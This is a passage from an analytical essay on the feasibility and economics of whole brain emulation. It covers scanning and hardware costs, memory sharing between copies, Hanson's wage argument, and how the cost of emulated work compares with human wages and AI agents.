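Igarashi (2025) based his forecast on trends in supercomputers and in how fast researchers are classifying cell types, mapping wiring and recording activity. He expects a cell-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, of a marmoset brain around 2044, and of a human brain later. A marmoset has roughly nine times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human about 135 times as many as a marmoset. If each tenfold increase in neurons kept taking about ten years, the human brain would follow in the mid-2060s. That is close to Sandberg's median, but the agreement means little, because Igarashi gives no date for a human brain and is forecasting a simulation, not an emulation.

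In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power, along with money for large scanning facilities, was most likely to hold back large-scale simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues call the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. They point out that datasets that cover both wiring and activity in the same animal are extremely rare.

Costs support Zanichelli and colleagues, at least for simple models. A billion dollars would buy enough hardware for a spiking emulation today, but there is no scan to run on it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron in the first worm connectome and costs roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, thousands of times more than the hardware. Schons describes a route to mapping a mouse brain in about five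 years for $100 million. Scaled up by volume, mapping a human brain this way would still cost $240 billion.

Hardware could still determine when a more detailed emulation becomes possible. A billion dollars would buy the recalculated level 5 speed in 2032 or 2042, depending on the number format. If the emulation ran at 1 per cent of the hardware's peak speed, the dates would be roughly 2044 and 2055, and a human brain map might exist by then. If an emulation had to track metabolites, hardware would probably be the last requirement to be met.

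How much warning people had would depend on whether hardware or neuroscience was the last obstacle. Sandberg notes that if it is hardware, working emulations of small animals should appear years before a human one. If it is neuroscience, powerful enough computers will already exist, and a breakthrough could follow a long period of little apparent progress.

AI could speed up data processing considerably. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of traced tissue an hour, according to Schons. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and a human brain 18 billion. The tool would have to become much faster or run in very many copies, both of which are possible with software. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in brain mapping and to make sophisticated simulations of circuits possible. How AI would shorten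 the experiments is less clear, since researchers must still raise animals, record from them and image their tissue.

AI could either bring forward or delay the date when the hardware for an emulation becomes affordable. An AI system that found a way to run the same model with a tenth of the operations would bring the date forward by about six years, as much as a tenfold cut in the price of chips. But AI companies are also competing for the memory an emulation needs. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. An algorithm that needed fewer operations would not reduce an emulation's memory costs unless it also stored each synapse in fewer bytes.

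## The cost of an emulated hour and of many copies

On 2026 hardware, a human-scale emulation with simple spiking neurons would cost about $12,000 for each hour it ran in real time. One with detailed dendrites would cost tens of millions. The cost of a subjective hour is

r × (H / (8,760 × Y) + k × W × p + S),

where r is the real-time factor. H is the price of the hardware and Y is how many years it lasts, so the first term spreads the price over every hour of the machine's life. W is its power in kilowatts, k allows for cooling, p is the price of a kilowatt-hour and S is the hourly cost of staff. The estimates below assume a five-year life, 20 per cent extra power for cooling, electricity at 8 cents and $1,000 an hour for staff. They also assume that the machine is never idle.

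### A spiking emulation

The event-driven spiking model takes up 2.5 petabytes, so it needs about 39,000 accelerators with 64 gigabytes each. Suppose each costs $15,000, including its share of the servers and network, and draws 0.6 kilowatts. The hardware then costs $586 million, and an hour in real time costs

$13,380 + $2,250 + $1,000 ≈ $16,600

for hardware, electricity and staff.

Accelerators with more memory reduce the cost. AMD's MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory, 50 per cent more than NVIDIA's Rubin (Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unleashes Instinct MI455X GPU, A 320 Billion Transistor Behemoth*), so about 5,800 of them could hold the model. AMD sells them in racks of 72 called Helios, which cost $5 million to $5.5 million each (Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*). The emulation needs 81 racks, which cost about $425 million. If each rack draws 200 kilowatts,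 the total cost is about $12,300 an hour.

Chip designers don't always prioritize memory. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that AMD's MI450X has less memory than the MI455X but keeps the Helios rack's throughput. This design suits some AI work but would make an emulation more expensive.

Rental prices vary more widely. In October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). The MI355X price and the first MI300X price below are the lowest in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*. The last row uses the cheapest memory in the December *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index*.

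| Accelerator | Memory | Number needed | Rent for each | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 31,250 | $2.74 | $86,000 |
| MI355X | 288 GB | 8,700 | $4.50 | $39,000 |
| MI300X | 192 GB | 13,000 | $1.11 | $14,500 |
| MI300X, cheapest offer | 192 GB | 13,000 | $0.50 | $6,500 |

Nobody could rent 13,000 linked accelerators at the price of the cheapest single one, so the estimates in the last two rows are optimistic. But rental prices may soon fall, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips in late 2026.

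All these figures assume real-time speed, which no human-scale simulation has reached. At the Digital Brain's best speed, a subjective hour would take 900,000 GPU-hours, or $900,000 even at $1 per GPU-hour.

### Memory, interconnect and processors

In his 2023 talk, Andregg divided the hardware for an emulation into memory, interconnect and processors, and estimated that networking equipment costs $10 per gigabit per second. He works for Fathom Radiant, which develops optical links between processors, so he has a commercial interest in how important communication is. His breakdown is still useful because the three parts have very different costs.

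Memory for the spiking model would cost $60 million to $110 million at the 2027 price of high-bandwidth chips. Processing power would cost about $6 million, even if the program used only 1 per cent of the hardware's peak speed. In the worst case, every synaptic event would send a four-byte message, and the network would have to carry 3.2 million gigabits a second, which would cost $32 million at Andregg's price. If short messages limited the links to 4.4 per cent of their bandwidth, as on LineShine without message combining, the network would cost $730 million and be the largest expense.

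If messages are combined well, the three parts cost $100 million to $150 million, about a third of the price of the Helios racks. Most of the remaining price is for arithmetic capacity that the emulation can't use. A machine designed for emulation could therefore be much cheaper, although its buyer would also have to pay for the design.

### More detailed neurons

Giving each neuron five compartments barely changes the memory needed but raises the computation needed to 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If the chips ran at 1 per cent of their peak speed, they would cost $570 million at Epoch AI's price for 16-bit computing. Servers and networking would add half as much again, bringing the cost of the hardware to about $850 million and the cost of an emulated hour to $24,000.

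On the same assumptions, the recalculated level 5 model, at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, needs $2 trillion of hardware and about 86 gigawatts of power, and an emulated hour costs $55 million. At level 6, if enough electricity existed to run the model, an hour would cost about $460 billion.

The comparison with wages uses $40 an hour as a typical wage in a rich country and $150 as a high one. The table assumes that arithmetic becomes ten times cheaper every 5.8 years. For memory, it uses both the roadmap's figure of 4.8 years and the slower pace since 2010, about 14 years. Each date is when both memory and arithmetic would be cheap enough to match the wage.

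| Model | Cost per hour in 2026 | Below $150, faster memory trend | Below $40, faster memory trend | Below $150, slower memory trend | Below $40, slower memory trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | $12,300 | 2036 | 2038 | 2053 | 2061 |
| Five compartments | $24,000 | 2039 | 2043 | 2053 | 2061 |
| Level 5, recalculated | $55 million | 2059 | 2062 | 2067 | 2075 |

The earliest dates require memory prices to start falling quickly again, and electricity and staff costs per emulation to fall as fast as hardware costs. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, $40 buys enough electricity to run about 420 kilowatts of equipment and its cooling for an hour, but the Helios racks would draw 16 megawatts. Even if the hardware were free, an emulated hour would therefore cost more than a typical hourly wage.

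### What copies can share

Running many copies of an emulation spreads the cost of the scan across them. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* reports the lowest estimate for scanning a human brain within a year, less than $100 million, from Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome. Scaling up an estimate for a mouse brain gives $240 billion. If a single emulation worked for 40,000 hours, about 20 years of full-time work, the scan would add $2,500 to $6 million to the cost of each hour. If a thousand copies each worked that long, it would add $2.50 to $6,000.

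Copies could also share the stored wiring. Each copy needs its own voltages and its own queue of incoming signals. If connections have delays of up to 354 time steps, as in CerebroSim, that takes about 1.4 kilobytes per neuron, or 0.12 petabytes for the brain. The other 2.38 petabytes describe synapses that are the same in every copy, as long as none of them learns. Memory for n copies is then

2.38 + 0.12n petabytes,

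so ten copies take 3.6 petabytes instead of 25. However many copies there are, the saving can't exceed a factor of about 20.

More realistic synapses reduce the memory saving. Short-term plasticity requires perhaps two four-byte variables per synapse in every copy, which lowers the maximum saving to a factor of 2.7. If each copy also learns and keeps its own weights, the maximum falls below two. A program could save memory at first by storing only the changed weights. But if each entry took eight bytes to record the synapse and its new strength, the list would be larger than a full table of four-byte weights once more than half the synapses had changed.

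Sharing memory reads is harder than sharing storage. A server running a language model can read the weights once and use them for many users at the same time, because their requests need the same weights. But an event-driven emulation reads a neuron's synapses only when that neuron fires, which at one spike a second is once in 10,000 steps. Even if a thousand copies were synchronised, 95 per cent of reads would serve only one copy. Collecting spikes for 1.5 milliseconds before reading would raise the average to about two copies per read.

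These figures assume that the copies fire independently. Copies that start in the same state and receive the same input would fire together, but they would also do the same work, so there would be little reason to run more than one.

Even perfect sharing of reads would save only about 14 per cent of the memory traffic, because most of it updates each copy's own neurons and incoming signals. If an MI455X can read 20 terabytes a second, each real-time copy needs the bandwidth of about 2,350 accelerators, compared with the 5,800 that a single emulation needs for capacity. Shared wiring could reduce the cost from $12,300 to about $5,000 an hour, but bandwidth would prevent further savings.

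A single emulation could reach the same $5,000 by running 2.5 times faster than real time, since it would use the same spare bandwidth. This saving would remain as the emulation learned. If the program also advanced each neuron 15 steps at a time to reduce memory traffic, the cost could fall to about $2,200.

### Hanson's wage argument

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that cheap copying would push wages down to nearly the cost of running an emulation. His example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more copies of her exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if it could earn enough to make its life worth living, even if it first had to repay a loan for its hardware.

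The copy can accept the same kind of offer, and so can its copies. Each new lawyer adds to the supply and lowers the wage, and the copying continues until the wage falls to the lowest the lawyer will accept. This can happen even if most lawyers refuse to be copied, because one competent lawyer willing to make many copies is enough. A large share of all contract lawyers could become copies of her.

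Hanson later told Gizmodo that the resulting wage would be the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra payment is needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Copying makes training very cheap per hour of work. At $12,300 an hour, 20,000 hours of training would cost $246 million, but if a thousand copies each worked 40,000 hours, training would add only about $6 to the cost of each hour. Each copy would still incur its own hardware cost.

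Besides a working emulation, the argument requires that copies can do the job well, that someone suitable agrees to be copied, and that the law allows it. Running a copy must also cost less than hiring a person, and the argument fails if another machine can do the work for less. Hanson himself expected some limits, because emulations might lack a good body, copies of one person might be too alike for creative work, and employers need time to absorb new workers.

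At today's prices, an emulated hour costs about 80 times as much as an hour of work from someone earning $150 an hour, so the premise that emulations would be cheaper than human workers fails. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggested that the first emulation might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions and the millionth perhaps thousands. A copy of a spiking-level emulation still needs $425 million of hardware if it doesn't share memory with another copy.

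Even if emulations were affordable, there might not be enough chips to run many of them. The world's AI computing power equals more than 15 million H100s. If each had 80 gigabytes of memory, together they could hold about 480 spiking emulations. A large order for more chips would raise the price of memory, and much of the money saved on wages would go to the owners of chips and factories.

Other equipment could become scarce too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that if the number of workers grows much faster than the supply of railways, buildings and machines, each additional worker produces less. This would lower wages, but copying would stop once another emulation produced less than it cost to run. Human wages could fall further than emulation wages, because an emulation that couldn't cover its hardware costs would probably be switched off.

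In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson distinguishes machines that make human work more valuable from those that replace it. As machines get cheaper, wages can rise while machines do only some jobs, then fall as fast as computer prices once machines can do most of them. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, agrees that wages would fall to subsistence if intelligent machines were cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people. But in a later Econlib piece (2016), he argues that biological humans could still live very well, like shareholders whose company employs many workers. That depends on how many people own shares, land or machines, because someone with only labour to sell would not benefit this way.

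Governments could ban copying, tax it or require every copy to start with enough money to live on. Hanson thinks anything short of strict worldwide enforcement would create a black market, because cheap emulations would be so profitable. In a talk on the economics of emulation, he also expected human wages to fall to the cost of competing machines unless governments took draconian measures. His reasoning is more convincing for an emulation that fits on a few cheap computers than for one that needs 81 racks and a 16-megawatt power supply. Early emulations should be fairly easy to find and regulate, but enforcement would get harder as hardware improved.

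### Competition from AI agents

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, leaving plenty of work for the emulations. This assumption now looks wrong, because companies already pay for AI agents to do work that Hanson expected emulations to do.

SaaStr's *An hour with our top AI agent cost $13.42* describes a session in which an AI marketing agent worked for 61 minutes and took 125 actions. That cost is less than California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour.

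| Worker | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| SaaStr's AI marketing agent | $13.42 |
| Person on California's minimum wage | $16.90 |
| Highly paid person | $150 |
| Spiking emulation, sharing wiring | $5,000 |
| Spiking emulation, Helios racks | $12,300 |
| Five-compartment emulation | $24,000 |
| Level 5 emulation, recalculated | $55 million |

An hour of an AI agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, and the cost varies greatly with the task. The philosopher Toby Ord used data from METR, which tests AI systems, to estimate what agents cost per hour of equivalent human work. GPT-5, released in 2025, cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. It failed about half the time at those lengths, so successful work costs more than these figures.

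A harder test is less favourable to agents. METR asked six AI models to speed up an already highly optimised program, a task on which people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1 per cent improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents stopped being cheaper than people after spending between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. At $12,300 an hour, an emulated programmer working at human speed would cost almost $200,000 for each 1 per cent improvement, so emulations are far more expensive than either people or agents, even where agents cost more than people.

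AI agents may also get cheaper even when accelerators do not. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that the price of AI tokens and the rent of GPUs moved in opposite directions during 2026. AI developers can use fewer operations per token or replace the model. An emulation can't be changed as freely, because it has to preserve the dynamics of a particular brain.

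At the 2023 workshop, Jacob Cannell called this the economic parity challenge. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of his talk, the total cost of scanning, imaging and running emulations used as workers must be no higher than the cost of AI systems with human-level abilities. Faster memory or a purpose-built machine would lower running costs, but many of the same improvements would also make AI systems cheaper.

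### Who could afford one

A large population of emulated workers is therefore unaffordable at any level of detail in 2026. If memory prices fell quickly, spiking and five-compartment emulations could become cheap enough to compete with people in the late 2030s or 2040s, though probably not with AI agents. Detailed level 5 emulations would not become cheap enough to compete with people until about 2060, and emulations that track metabolites would not until the 2080s or later.

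A few expensive emulations could still be worth running for purposes other than cheap labour, such as research. A hundred subjective hours of a spiking emulation would cost about $1.2 million, which a large neuroscience project could afford. Researchers could save the emulation's state, start two copies from it and give a simulated drug to only one. The two copies would be more closely matched than any two people in an experiment. With the detailed level 5 model, $1.2 million would pay for little more than a minute of subjective time.

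People who wanted an emulation to continue their own lives could not use an AI agent or hired worker instead. Running a spiking emulation continuously would cost about $108 million a year, which only the very rich could afford. Running it for one hour a week would cost about $640,000 a year, plus storage between sessions, if other users paid for the machine the rest of the week. But these people would need a model that learns, which would cost more because it takes more memory.
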